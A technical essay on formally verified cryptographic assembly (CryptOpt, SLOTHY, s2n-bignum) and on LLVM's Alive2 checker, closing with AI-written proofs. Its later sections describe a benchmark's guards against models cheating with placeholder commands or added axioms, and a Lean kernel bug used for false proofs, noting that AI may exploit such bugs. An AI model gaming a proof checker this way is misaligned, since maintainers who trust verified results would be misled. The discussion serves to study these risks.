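Every change CryptOpt makes should preserve what the program computes, but a bug in CryptOpt could produce one that doesn't. Kuepper and colleagues therefore use translation validation to check its final output, so they only have to prove the checker correct.

The checker first runs both Fiat Cryptography's list of operations and the assembly on symbols instead of numbers, a technique called symbolic execution. It tracks which expression every register, flag and memory location holds after each instruction.

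The checker keeps these expressions in a shared table with numbered entries. Before adding a new expression, it puts it into a standard form by merging nested sums, dropping zeros, sorting the terms and applying other algebraic rules. If the table already has that expression, the checker reuses the entry. It reports success if every output of the assembly has the same entry number as the matching output of the original.

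The two programs above add the same three values for the upper word in different orders. Suppose that s1 is entry 1, p1 is entry 2 and c0 is entry 3:

| Program | Expression | Standard form | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat Cryptography's list | p1 + s1 + c0 | sum of 1, 2, 3 | 4 (new) |
| First assembly version | s1 + c0 | sum of 1, 3 | 5 (new) |
| First assembly version | p1 + entry 5 | sum of 1, 2, 3 | 4 |
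| Second assembly version | p1 + s1 + c0 | sum of 1, 2, 3 | 4 |

Both versions reach entry 4, so both are correct at this point. If one had used c1 by mistake, it would have reached a different entry and the checker would not have reported success. The checker may also reject a correct program because it lacks the rule needed to prove that two expressions are equal, which is inconvenient but does not let incorrect code through.

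The proof in Coq establishes that whenever the checker reports success, the assembly gives the right result for every allowed input. It also establishes that the assembly restores the registers its caller relies on and leaves unrelated memory alone. Each algebraic rule has its own proof, so neither a bad rule nor a bug in the table can let a wrong program through. Alive2, the checker that LLVM developers use for compiler rewrites, instead relies on a large general-purpose solver that its users have to trust. Checking a Curve25519 multiplication took 0.29 seconds on average, and the slowest function took about five minutes. (Curve25519 is the elliptic curve behind X25519.)

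### What the proof depends on

The small trusted base includes the model of the processor, which is an interpreter for x86-64 instructions written in Coq, and the high-level program that defines the arithmetic. People also have to trust Coq itself, the conversion of the checker from Coq into a runnable program, and the assembler that turns the assembly into machine code. They no longer have to trust GCC or Clang for these functions.

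The theorem also makes assumptions about the function's surroundings, such as that the stack is valid and nothing else writes to the function's part of it. BoringSSL's multiplication routine relies heavily on the last assumption, because it stores 16 words in the 128 bytes below the stack pointer without moving the pointer to reserve them. This is safe on Linux, where the convention for 64-bit programs protects exactly those 128 bytes when a signal interrupts the program. Without that convention, an interruption could corrupt a half-finished multiplication, even though the proof would still be valid.

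The theorem does not cover timing, but Kuepper and colleagues argue separately that CryptOpt's output is constant-time. Fiat Cryptography's lists of operations contain no branches and no explicit memory accesses. CryptOpt's starting program accesses memory only at fixed distances from the stack pointer or from the arrays passed to the function. Each change either keeps the pattern of branches and memory accesses or adds accesses at addresses that don't depend on secrets. By induction, no sequence of changes can make the branches or memory addresses depend on a secret.

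This argument concerns the search program, which nobody is supposed to need to trust. However, the checker offers some independent protection. It rejects jumps and accepts only addresses at fixed distances from known starting points, so a program that leaked a secret through a branch or an address should fail the check. Protection against timing leaks still assumes that each instruction takes the same time whatever its operands are. The instructions listed for the checker do not include division, which takes variable time on many processors.

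### How much faster the code is

Kuepper and colleagues tested multiplication and squaring for nine primes on eight processors, five from Intel and three from AMD. They compared CryptOpt's output with the same functions compiled from Fiat Cryptography's C code. The mean speedup was 1.42 over GCC and 1.19 over Clang, but it varied a lot between primes:

| Multiplication for | Speedup over GCC | Speedup over Clang |
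|---|---|---|
| P-256 | 1.79 | 1.27 |
| secp256k1 (Bitcoin's curve) | 1.73 | 1.34 |
| Curve25519 | 1.14 | 1.19 |
| Curve448 | 0.95 | 1.02 |

For Curve448, GCC's version was slightly faster. Curve448's multiplication function has more than 500 instructions, and Kuepper and colleagues suspect that one small change affects its running time too little to guide the search.

Handwritten assembly, which cryptographic libraries already use, is stronger competition than compilers. When Kuepper and colleagues put CryptOpt's functions into OpenSSL's two assembly versions of Curve25519, one fell from 543,000 processor cycles to 539,000 and the other rose from 463,000 to 478,000. On average, then, the search roughly matched the experts. On the two newest Intel processors, CryptOpt's versions were the fastest tested, though Kuepper and colleagues expected handwritten code to catch up.

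A second study used CryptOpt to compile the C code of libsecp256k1, Bitcoin Core's library for signatures. The result was on average 1.05 times as fast as the library's handwritten assembly. The study did not use the checker, because it could not yet handle this code and the C version had no proof to start from anyway. The speedup is also less impressive because the library's ordinary C code was already faster than its assembly, at 545,000 cycles against 561,000. CryptOpt's unverified version took 538,000 cycles, about 1 per cent less than the C code. A verified version, built from Fiat Cryptography's arithmetic, took 545,000, so it added a proof without running slower than the C code.

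### The patches to BoringSSL

BoringSSL had used code from Fiat Cryptography for years. Erbsen (2017) added it for the curve P-256 in *ec/p256.c*. On 64-bit processors the change in speed was within measurement noise, but on 32-bit processors key exchange became 40 per cent slower. Erbsen attributed this to replacing a variable-time method with a constant-time one. The project accepted the patch, so it was already willing to give up some speed for safer code.

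BoringSSL's *Add saturated X25519 for x86_64+ADX running Linux* used CryptOpt's assembly to increase the number of X25519 operations per second by 31.2 per cent. *Use ADX asm for Curve25519 base-point multiplication* then used the same routines for Ed25519 signatures, making signing 25.5 per cent faster and key generation 26.9 per cent faster. David Benjamin reviewed both patches. He could ask Erbsen about the tools, because Erbsen had co-authored both Fiat Cryptography and CryptOpt and was also working on BoringSSL.

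Random search probably doesn't account for all of the speedup. BoringSSL's earlier 64-bit code split each number into five words of about 51 bits, which left room for carries. The new code uses four full 64-bit words. In the OpenSSL measurements by Kuepper and colleagues, handwritten assembly with four words was 17 per cent faster than handwritten assembly with five.

The description of the X25519 patch consisted of its title and one benchmark result, with no mention of CryptOpt. The patch contained two assembly files with no explanatory comments, 528 lines of C for the surrounding arithmetic, and a check that the processor supports the necessary instructions. The squaring routine shows what a reader would have had to deal with. These lines are scattered through it:

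```
mov  r12, -0x3
inc  r12             r12 is now -2
...
inc  r12             r12 is now -1
...
inc  r12             r12 is now 0
...
adox rdi, r12        adds 0 and a carry
```

The routine runs two chains of additions at once. The `adcx` instructions keep their carry in the carry flag, and the `adox` instructions keep theirs in the overflow flag. Each `inc` clears the overflow flag and leaves the carry flag alone, so a new `adox` chain can start without disturbing the other chain. The register being incremented looks like a loop counter, although the routine has no loop. The routine never uses the register's values of −2 and −1, but the third `inc` brings it to zero, and the routine then uses it whenever it needs a zero. Deleting any of these apparently useless `inc` lines would make the result wrong.

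A patient reader needs several minutes to work out this one register, and doing so gives little evidence that the rest of the routine is correct. The two new tests call the routines with zeros as inputs and check only the calling convention, the rules about which registers a function must preserve for its caller. BoringSSL's existing X25519 tests exercise the arithmetic on processors that support the new code, but they are very unlikely to reach the rarest carries, so the maintainers depend on the checker for those.

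### Edits after generation

BoringSSL's developers added annotations to the assembly that CryptOpt produced. The annotations record where each function saved its caller's registers. When a program crashes, a debugging tool needs this information to unwind the stack, that is, to work back through the functions that called one another.

Editing verified code by hand normally invalidates the proof. But this checker accepts any assembly file as input, however it was produced, so the developers could rerun it on the edited versions. They did so, according to the README in BoringSSL's *Fiat Cryptography* directory. If the proof had been about CryptOpt itself, editing the output would have meant losing the guarantee.

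The annotations don't affect what the processor computes, so the checker can't find mistakes in them. Unit tests cover the unwinding, along with other edits that adapt the files to the conventions of different systems. The calling-convention tests partly overlap with the theorem, which already covers restoring the caller's registers. These tests are still useful because they run on a real processor, while the theorem is about a model of one.

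The C code has weaker protection. Developers edited some of the generated functions by hand to use each platform's own instructions for operations such as addition with carry. They marked each place with "NOTE: edited after generation", but there is no mention in the README of a new proof or check for these edits. Other comments in the 2023 file record which instructions Clang 14 chose for selecting between two values, so someone evidently inspected the compiler's output.

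### The README as a provenance record

BoringSSL's older *Fiat* README contained little more than a licence note and a statement that Fiat had generated some of the code. The newer one distinguishes between code from different tools. It explains where the CryptOpt files came from, why people edited them, how the editors rechecked the arithmetic and what they left to unit tests. A maintainer who has never heard of CryptOpt can therefore find out what to do after changing one of these files.

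The README gives more detail about another kind of generated code. For routines that don't need optimised assembly, BoringSSL uses C translated from programs written in a language called Bedrock2. The README identifies the exact version of the Fiat Cryptography source file behind the P-256 point operations, which combine points on the curve. The supporting code that has no proof is in a file named `bedrock_unverified_platform.c.inc`, so readers can tell from the name that it is unverified.

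The README doesn't give the version of CryptOpt that produced the files, the processor it ran on or the random choices it made, so someone who ran the search again would get different assembly. Anybody can still recheck the existing files without repeating the search, so this matters less than it would for FFTW, whose developers fix the generator and regenerate everything.

The assembly files have needed routine maintenance. Soon after the first patch, a developer had to add the new assembly to another build script, and commented in BoringSSL's *Add fiat_curve25519_adx.S to generate_build_files.py* that "we have too many build systems". By April 2024, a list of source files from BoringSSL (2024) also included multiplication and squaring routines for P-256. In May, Erbsen (2024), *use AT&T syntax in fiat_p256_adx*, converted these routines to AT&T syntax, which reverses the order of the operands.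 The commit message links to the conversion code but doesn't mention another run of the checker. By 2025, the directory held four assembly files, two for Curve25519 and two for P-256.

BoringSSL's developers have also tried to maintain less assembly. Their change *Replace most of P-256 assembly code with C* made P-256 operations about 1 per cent faster on average in the standard build for 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, but about 9 per cent slower on 64-bit ARM. They later restored the assembly in *Revert "Replace most of P-256 assembly code with C"*, which explains that the C version seemed to have made some configurations significantly slower. By then other changes depended on the new code, so the developers had to undo four of them and reapply two.

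## Solver-optimised assembly in Amazon's cryptography library, and the proofs behind it

Amazon started its cryptographic library, AWS-LC, in 2020 from a copy of BoringSSL. At first it also used Fiat Cryptography's code for X25519. Amazon later replaced this code with assembly that runs about twice as fast on its Graviton2 processors. It used a program called SLOTHY to choose the order of the assembly instructions and the registers they use.

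The checker for CryptOpt's output is automatic, but it can't handle loops because it rejects jumps. Amazon's proofs cover loops and, more recently, timing, but people have had to write most of them. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) reports 860,000 lines of proof for 615 arithmetic routines.

### Scheduling as a constraint problem

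SLOTHY takes assembly that a person has written for clarity and rearranges it to run faster. According to its documentation, SLOTHY first works out which instructions depend on the results of others. It then writes down the conditions that every valid arrangement must meet, passes them to a general-purpose constraint solver, and converts the solution back into assembly.

Here is a small example:

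```
1   mul  t, a, b      t = a × b
2   add  x, t, c      x = t + c
3   mul  t, d, e      t = d × e
4   add  y, t, f      y = t + f
5   add  z, g, h      z = g + h
```

Suppose a processor starts at most one instruction per cycle, in the order given, and has to wait three cycles for the result of a multiplication. It starts the last of these instructions in cycle 9 and sits idle for four cycles before then.

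The solver's unknowns are the cycles s1 to s5 in which the instructions start, and the register that holds each product. It has to respect these conditions:

- No two instructions start in the same cycle.
- Each addition waits for its product, so s2 ≥ s1 + 3 and s4 ≥ s3 + 3.
- If both products use the same register, one addition must read it before the other multiplication overwrites it, so s2 < s3 or s4 < s1.

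The goal is to start the last instruction as early as possible. With both products in `t`, the best possible answer is cycle 8. If the second product gets its own register, `u`, the third condition no longer applies and the answer is cycle 5:

| Cycle | As written | Solver's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = a × b | t = a × b |
| 2 | idle | u = d × e |
| 3 | idle | z = g + h |
| 4 | x = t + c | x = t + c |
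| 5 | t = d × e | y = u + f |
| 6 | idle | |
| 7 | idle | |
| 8 | y = t + f | |
| 9 | z = g + h | |

In loops, SLOTHY can also start part of the next iteration before the current one has finished, which programmers call software pipelining.

CryptOpt times its candidates on a real processor, whereas SLOTHY uses a simplified model of one. Using a model lets the solver prove that an arrangement is the best possible, but only for that model. In a 20-instruction example from the documentation, the solver found an arrangement with 19 idle cycles, then one with 18, and proved within 0.16 seconds that none has fewer. Code with up to 150 instructions can take hours, and longer code needs shortcuts.

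Even in the small example, each addition has moved away from its multiplication. In a routine with hundreds of instructions, many calculations interleave like this. The output also suits only one kind of processor. *Adoption of High-Assurance and Highly Performant Cryptographic Algorithms at AWS* (Kostic, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reports that X25519 code tuned for Graviton3 was 51 per cent slower on Graviton2 than Graviton2's own version, and that code tuned for Graviton2 was 39 per cent slower on Graviton3 than Graviton3's own version. AWS-LC therefore carries several versions of the same routine, and a reviewer would find all of them hard to read.

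### Proving the readable version first

The fast routines belong to s2n-bignum, the part of AWS-LC that does arithmetic on large numbers. Amazon's engineers prove them correct in HOL Light, a theorem prover written by John Harrison, who now works at Amazon. Every proof has to pass through a kernel of about 400 lines that contains the basic rules of logic, so a bug elsewhere in the prover can't make it accept a false statement.

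In *Soundness of s2n-bignum Formal Verification* (2026), a document in the s2n-bignum repository, Harrison explains what the theorems mean. Each is a Hoare triple, meaning that if the processor starts in a state that meets a precondition, such as having the inputs in the right places, it will eventually reach a state that meets a postcondition, such as having the correct product in the output buffer. An added frame condition lists everything that may have changed by then. The theorems are about the bytes in the assembled file, so they don't depend on the assembler translating the source correctly.

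For some routines, Amazon has both a readable version and an optimised one. People prove the readable version correct, then prove that the two versions are equivalent. An ordinary Hoare triple describes one run of one program, so Mazzucato and colleagues built a relational logic, which describes two runs together. Leaving out the frame condition, a relational triple has this form:

If (s₀, s₁) ∈ P, then (s₀′, s₁′) ∈ Q for every s₀′ that the first program can reach from s₀ in n₀ steps and every s₁′ that the second can reach from s₁ in n₁ steps.

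For equivalence, P requires the two programs to have the same inputs and Q requires the same outputs. Scratch registers, unused stack memory and the code itself may differ. The word "every" is necessary because some x86 instructions leave a flag in an unpredictable state.

The step counts n₀ and n₁ can depend on the starting states. They are necessary because a program can reach the same instruction several times. Mazzucato and colleagues give the example of a loop that adds 1 to a register until it reaches 3. At the comparison instruction, the register eventually holds 2 and eventually holds 3, but never both at once. Without step counts, the logic could not safely combine two true statements about the same instruction.

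Mazzucato and colleagues proved in HOL Light that if the readable version is correct and the optimised version is equivalent to it, the optimised version is correct too. Engineers can also chain equivalence proofs, checking each stage of an optimisation separately. The team did this for Montgomery reduction, a method for fast modular arithmetic, where the stages included switching to vector instructions, pipelining the inner loop and running SLOTHY.

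Much of the equivalence proof is automatic. When SLOTHY has only reordered instructions and renamed registers, the prover runs the readable version on symbolic inputs and records each instruction's result. It then runs the optimised version, using a list that matches each instruction with its original, and proves that the results agree. In the small example, the fourth instruction of the optimised version matches the second of the original, and both produce ab + c. If SLOTHY had wrongly put both products in `t`, the fourth instruction would produce de + c and the proof would fail. Because the proof would catch such errors, SLOTHY is not part of the trusted base.

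People still have to define which inputs and outputs must match for each pair of programs. The proofs for 15 pairs of routines came to 19,000 lines. The optimisations raised throughput by up to 38 per cent in basic arithmetic for the curves P-256, P-384 and P-521, and by up to 23 per cent in operations on their points.

### Proving constant time

The same logic can prove that code is constant-time when it is used to compare two runs of the same program. Mazzucato and colleagues extended the processor model to record a list of every memory access, with its address and size, and every branch, with its destination. A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same list, whatever the secret inputs are.

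Suppose a routine compares a secret key with a guess one byte at a time and stops at the first difference. It makes one pair of memory reads if the first byte is wrong and at least two pairs if it is right. Because the reads depend on the key, the routine cannot be proved constant-time, and an attacker could use its timing to guess the key byte by byte. A safe version always reads every byte and combines the differences at the end.

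Proving this directly requires simulating the program twice. Alternatively, an engineer can write a function that calculates the list of events from the public inputs alone, then prove that every run produces that list. This takes only one simulation, which can also be used for the correctness proof. For a 1,033-instruction routine that computes inverses modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19, the combined proof had 2,633 lines, compared with 2,303 for correctness alone.

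The same machinery proves memory safety, meaning that a routine stays within the memory it is allowed to use. The original theorems did not fully cover this because they compared only the first and last states. A routine could read outside its buffers, or overwrite something and then restore it, without violating the theorem. Since late 2025, all the s2n-bignum functions that AWS-LC uses have had proofs of both constant-time execution and memory safety, except a sampling routine for ML-KEM, a post-quantum method described below. That routine is deliberately variable-time because it handles only public data, and it lacks a memory-safety proof because engineers normally prove the two properties together.

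### What the speed and the proofs cost

In *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, Peng (2024) reports that Curve25519 point multiplications on a Graviton2 rose from 6,497 to 12,868 a second, an increase of 98 per cent. Kostic and colleagues report an average improvement of 153 per cent for a set of X25519 and Ed25519 operations on the same processor.

SLOTHY accounts for only part of the improvement. The new code also uses Emil Lenngren's technique of spreading the multiplications across the processor's ordinary and vector units so that both work at once. Lenngren had interleaved his code by hand, and SLOTHY's developers first had to undo this to give their program a clean version to start from.

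Writing, proving and integrating the new X25519 and Ed25519 code took about one person-year. Kostic and colleagues thought the effort was worthwhile at Amazon's scale, which they put at 50 million encrypted-connection requests a second. At that rate, a fault affecting one request in a billion would occur every 20 seconds.

Other parts of AWS-LC, such as its hash functions, have proofs made with different tools, and every change to the library has to pass them. In 2024 these proofs added about 30 minutes to the automated checks, mostly to build Fiat Cryptography for the proofs in Coq. Peng estimates that about 16 of 616 pull requests in 2023, or 2.6 per cent, needed proof repairs. This is a modest burden for AWS-LC's contributors, but the 30 minutes don't include s2n-bignum's HOL Light proofs. Those run in s2n-bignum's own automated checks, and Harrison notes that they may be too slow for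 routine builds in projects that import the code.

### Post-quantum and disk encryption

Amazon has since applied these methods beyond elliptic curves, to ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key in a way that should resist quantum computers. The US standards institute NIST published ML-KEM in 2024. Amazon helped start mlkem-native, an open-source implementation with a C front end and assembly for the slowest parts, and imported it into AWS-LC. Amazon reports that the new code runs ML-KEM operations roughly 2.0 to 2.4 times as fast as the reference C code. On a Graviton3 server, key generation rose from 29,617 operations a second to 71,134.

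ML-KEM works with remainders modulo 3,329, which the code stores in signed 16-bit integers with a maximum of 32,767. Reducing every result immediately would be slow, so the code reduces numbers only when they might overflow. Nine remainders can always be added safely, but the sum of ten can exceed the maximum. Ten random remainders overflow less than once in 10¹⁴ tries, so random testing would almost certainly miss the overflow.

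For each C function, developers write a contract that states which memory the function may use and how large its numbers can get. CBMC, the C Bounded Model Checker, then checks that no function can break its contract. The assembly has HOL Light proofs. For assembly that SLOTHY has optimised, engineers write proofs that don't depend on the order of the instructions or the choice of registers. They can then run SLOTHY again for another processor and keep the same proof, without needing a separate equivalence proof.

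AES-XTS, which encrypts data on disks, was harder because the code must handle inputs from 16 bytes to 16 megabytes, including those that end in an incomplete block. AWS-LC already had an assembly version that processed five blocks at a time. Its loop had several exits and changed its counter in several places, and SLOTHY could not optimise it. Amazon's *Formally verified AES-XTS* describes how engineers simplified the loop to suit SLOTHY and kept all 15 round keys in registers instead of reloading eight of them from memory.

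The new version was only slightly faster, and the gain was smaller on more advanced chips because they already reorder instructions as they run. The main benefit was that people could read the code and prove it correct. Its correctness proof is the largest in s2n-bignum so far. When Amazon described the work, the constant-time and memory-safety proofs covered only the part that handles incomplete blocks.

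### Gaps around the proofs

A proof that code meets its specification is useful only if the specification is correct. The specification for multiplication is a short formula that a reviewer can check against a textbook. The one for AES-XTS is a long description of steps, so Amazon's engineers tested it on examples before proving the assembly against it.

The theorems also have preconditions that the calling code must meet. Some routines require inputs already smaller than the prime, while others give no guarantee if the input and output buffers overlap. These preconditions aren't necessarily visible in a function's C declaration, and reviewers check the calls by hand.

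The processor model could also be wrong. Harrison and colleagues wrote it from the manufacturers' manuals, and a mistake in the model could invalidate many proofs. To look for such mistakes, the project's automated checks run random instructions on both the model and a real processor for 30 minutes on eight cores. The model leaves out speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions before it knows whether they are needed, so the constant-time proofs don't rule out attacks that exploit it.

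The bytes that run may also differ from the bytes that were proved correct. AWS-LC's users assemble the source files themselves, and neither s2n-bignum nor mlkem-native systematically checks that the result matches the proved bytes. According to the mlkem-native project's list of risks, some assemblers swap the operands of an addition to save space, which is harmless in itself but produces a slightly different program from the one in the proof. a16z crypto's *Formal verification of field kernels* describes a checker that compares compiled Rust code with the proved bytes. However, the compiler normally copies the arithmetic directly into the functions that use it, and the proof doesn't cover the machine code around each copy.

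In mlkem-native, nobody has proved that the C code computes ML-KEM correctly. CBMC checks its memory use and number ranges, and tests check its answers. CBMC has no small kernel, so it relies on far more trusted code than HOL Light does. Where C calls assembly, people keep the two sets of specifications consistent by hand. For one routine, the HOL Light theorem requires inputs with an absolute value of at most 8,191, while the C contract requires it to be below 8,192. These bounds are equivalent, but if someone wrote 8,193 in the contract by mistake, CBMC could accept a call that the theorem doesn't cover. Comments in both files remind developers to change the two specifications together.

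### Bugs next to verified code

Bugs in verified software do tend to appear in such gaps. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months examining three research systems that spread work or data over several servers. They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
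| Specifications and their tests | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

One server crashed because its developers had assumed that a single call to the operating system would return a client's whole request, when it could return only part. In another system, the verified algorithm assumed a reliable network, but the code around it used one that could lose or duplicate messages. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for these boundaries that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the absence of protocol bugs is striking because such bugs are common in unverified systems.

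A 2026 test of software that AI had both written and verified gave a similar result. Ten AI agents had built lean-zip, a compression library, and proved parts of it correct in the theorem prover Lean. One of the main theorems is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for inputs under a gigabyte. This would also be true of a program that left the data unchanged, so the theorem alone does not show that lean-zip compresses anything.

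The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test in which another AI agent looked for faults in the code without seeing the proofs. The agent ran the program about 106 million times on generated inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere. The part that reads ZIP files, which had no proofs, used the size stated in the file without checking it and could run out of memory. Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs, added 24 bytes to the requested buffer size without checking for overflow, so a request for 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes produced a buffer of 23 bytes. Lean (2026) fixed the runtime bug in version 4.29.1, released on 14 April.

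Users may not know where the verified part ends. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) reports several bugs in libcrux, a cryptographic library advertised as formally verified, and criticises its marketing. One of the bugs let an attacker crash the code that decrypts messages. A week after the article appeared, Bhargavan wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026) that Cryspen, which develops libcrux, had begun revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely. Amazon's published lists of risks also clarify the limits of its guarantees, and give reviewers a place to start.

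### Who will write the proofs

SLOTHY can optimise a routine in minutes or hours, but proving a new kind of routine correct may take weeks. Machines will probably have to write the proofs too if they are to produce much more code like this.

*s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, March 2026) turned the library's existing proofs into a test of whether language models can write such proofs. Each of the 2,284 problems gives a statement from s2n-bignum and asks for a proof that HOL Light accepts. Some are simple identities about bits that take two steps to prove. Another 859 concern the correctness of code, and for the largest of these, HOL Light takes several hours to check even a correct proof.

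The benchmark has several guards against cheating. HOL Light has a placeholder command that accepts any statement without proof, and it lets users add new axioms. The grader compares the list of axioms before and after each answer and marks any difference as cheating. It also checks that the answer is a single valid expression, so that a model can't add extra commands. Because the original proofs are public and a model may have memorised them, the benchmark can rewrite the statements with every type spelled out, though this works for only about 70 per cent of the problems.

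OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex solved 4.4 per cent of the problems at medium effort and 5.3 per cent at high effort. But the model had one attempt at each problem and saw only the statement to prove, without the surrounding definitions. It also couldn't run HOL Light to find out why a proof had failed, as people normally do.

Amazon's engineers got much better results by working with a model. Kostic and Chapman (2026) describe proofs for ML-DSA, the signature method related to ML-KEM, in *Formally Verified Post-Quantum Cryptography at Scale*. They had written all the HOL Light proofs for ML-KEM by hand. For ML-DSA, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the ML-KEM code and proof for a routine, along with the matching ML-DSA code, and asked for a proof of the ML-DSA code. They started with the number-theoretic transform, which resembles the Fourier transform but uses remainders instead of complex numbers. Claude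 drafted the proof and Kostic corrected it with Claude's help. The proofs for the transform and its inverse took two weeks.

The second task was to prove a sampling routine correct. The routine's ML-KEM version has 150 lines of code and 2,800 lines of proof. This time Claude could run HOL Light itself, and the proof took one week, with Kostic still guiding the work. Both tasks had a close example to copy, and Kostic and Chapman next aimed to produce proofs without one.

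Some AI-written proofs have already gone into the proof tools. Bernstein (2026) points to a change in HOL Light's repository in which a language model had translated proofs from mathematics textbooks. Other projects have used AI to verify code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes a process that translates production cryptographic code from Rust into Lean, where AI provers help complete the proofs. The C library *libshrincs* (2026) has proofs both that its code meets its specification and that the specification is secure. Its developers write that proving this would have been prohibitively difficult before the language models of 2026.

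Models have improved quickly since the March test. On 29 October, Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026) listed four systems that had solved every problem in its set of mathematical proofs in Lean, one of them at an average cost of 56 cents. Proofs about assembly require other skills, such as tracking registers and overlapping memory, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score of 5 per cent almost certainly understates what current models can do.

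If the prover is sound, maintainers only need to read the statement that an AI-written proof proves, not the proof itself. But provers can have bugs. In July 2026, someone published a Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, is false. The proof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, and an independent checker also accepted it. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) used the same bug to prove that 0 = 1. A fix was available four days after the false proof appeared, but Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, warned that "this is going to keep happening" because AI is good at exploiting such bugs.

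Nobody has found a bug of this kind in HOL Light's kernel since 2003. Harrison also finds it somewhat reassuring that proof engineers are not adversaries and would only trigger a bug in the underlying software by accident. That argument is weaker for a language model that keeps trying until the prover accepts something, because it could find such a bug without anyone intending it to. Comparing axioms would not necessarily reveal the problem, since the false Collatz proof added none. HOL Light users can recheck their proofs with a separate program, but as the Lean case showed, this only helps if the second checker doesn't have the same flaw.

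## Small rewrite rules in the LLVM compiler and the Alive2 checker

The LLVM compiler contains thousands of small rewrite rules, and people keep proposing more, so its developers couldn't spend weeks proving each one correct, as Amazon's engineers can with a cryptographic routine. They use a checker called Alive2, which proves many of these rules correct automatically. Reviewers can then spend more of their time deciding whether a rule is worth having.

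LLVM first translates a program into an intermediate representation (IR), a simple language between source code and machine code. A peephole optimisation replaces a few IR instructions at a time with more efficient ones. For example, LLVM replaces (x XOR −1) + 3333 with 3332 − x. The XOR flips every bit of x, which gives −x − 1, and adding 3333 to that gives 3332 − x.

Most of these rules are in a part of LLVM called InstCombine. *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive* (Lopes, Menendez and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,028 of them in about 15,600 lines of C++. InstCombine now has more than 50,000 lines, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

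A rule applies wherever its pattern occurs, so a wrong one can break programs whose source code is correct. The slides for *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive* describe a 2006 bug in GCC that could remove valid comparisons between pointers. Some programs lost their bounds checks, which stop them from accessing memory outside an array, and rereading their source code would not have revealed the problem.

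### Why equality is the wrong test

Some IR operations have no single correct result, so a rule can't be judged only by whether the old and new code always give the same result. Reading uninitialised memory gives an undefined value, `undef`, which can be different each time the program uses it. An addition can also be flagged as never overflowing. If it overflows anyway, the result is `poison`, which spreads to any arithmetic that uses it.

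Replacing x * 2 with x + x is safe for every ordinary number, but it can change the result if x is undefined. x * 2 uses x only once, so the result is always even. In x + x, each use of x may get a different value, such as 0 and then 1, which gives a total of 1. If the compiler has already deleted some code because the result could never be odd, the program might then behave incorrectly.

The opposite rule, which replaces x + x with x * 2, is safe because the old code could return any number and the new code returns only even ones. New code is called a refinement of old code when, on every input, it can do only what the old code could have done.

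| Rule | Old results if x is undefined | New results | Refinement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| x * 2 → x + x | even numbers | all numbers | no |
| x + x → x * 2 | all numbers | even numbers | yes |

An equality test would reject both rules, as well as replacing x + 1 > x with "true" for signed numbers in C. In 8 bits, 127 + 1 wraps round to −128 on ordinary processors, so the comparison would be false. But C leaves signed overflow undefined, so the compiler may ignore that case. Lopes and Regehr write in *Alive2 Part 1* that compilers often change the meaning of code, "but in allowed ways".

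LLVM also has a `freeze` instruction, which picks one arbitrary value for an undefined input and keeps it. If the compiler freezes x first, x + x is always even and the unsafe rule becomes safe.

### How the solver looks for a counterexample

Alive2 translates the old and new code into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a general-purpose solver. Leaving aside poison and memory, it asks Z3 to find an input x and a result r such that:

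- the new code can return r on input x
- the old code cannot return r on input x, whatever values its undefined inputs take

For the unsafe rule with x undefined, the conditions are:

```
u1 + u2 = r     for some u1 and u2
2 * u  != r     for every u
```

Z3 can return the counterexample u1 = 0, u2 = 1 and r = 1. A counterexample to the safe rule would need an r that equals 2 * u for some u but does not equal u1 + u2 for any u1 and u2. No such r exists, because u1 and u2 can both equal u. When Z3 proves that no counterexample exists, Alive2 reports that the rule is correct.

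*Alive2* (Lopes, Lee and colleagues, 2021) describes how the checker splits this question into smaller ones. For example, it checks that the new code returns poison only where the old code did, and that the new code crashes or otherwise misbehaves only where the old code could. It then compares ordinary results and the contents of memory.

Alive2's results depend on Z3 being correct. While developing Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs that could make Z3 give wrong answers, along with other Z3 bugs, including crashes. All but one of these bugs had been fixed by 2021.

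### What the checkers found in LLVM

Alive, the predecessor of Alive2, required people to rewrite each rule in a special language. Lopes and colleagues translated 334 of InstCombine's 1,028 rules and found eight that were wrong, all of which LLVM's developers confirmed and fixed. Six of the eight were among the only 44 rules they had translated from the file for multiplication, division and remainders.

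One of the eight rules replaced −(x / C) with x / (−C), where C is a constant. This saves an instruction, but it can change the result even though the two expressions are equal in ordinary algebra. Signed 8-bit integers run from −128 to 127, so negating −128 gives −128 again. If x and C are both −128, x / C is 1 and the original code returns −1, but the new code still divides by −128 and returns 1.

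Alive also caught mistakes before they reached the compiler. In August 2014, a developer proposed a patch that made one standard benchmark 3.8 per cent faster. Lopes and colleagues used Alive to find bugs in the first two versions and to prove the correctness of the third, which kept the speedup.

Alive2 removed the need to translate rules by hand. It takes a function before and after LLVM has optimised it and checks whether the new version refines the old one, so it can also check optimisations outside InstCombine. Lopes and colleagues ran it on about 36,000 functions from LLVM's own tests and detected 121 refinement violations. Of these, 43 were optimisations that handled undefined values incorrectly, and 15 came from bugs in Alive2 or from tests designed to fail. The team reported 47 new bugs, of which 28 had been fixed when the paper appeared.

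LLVM had been passing these tests because they compare its output with saved text, and nobody had noticed that the saved text was wrong.

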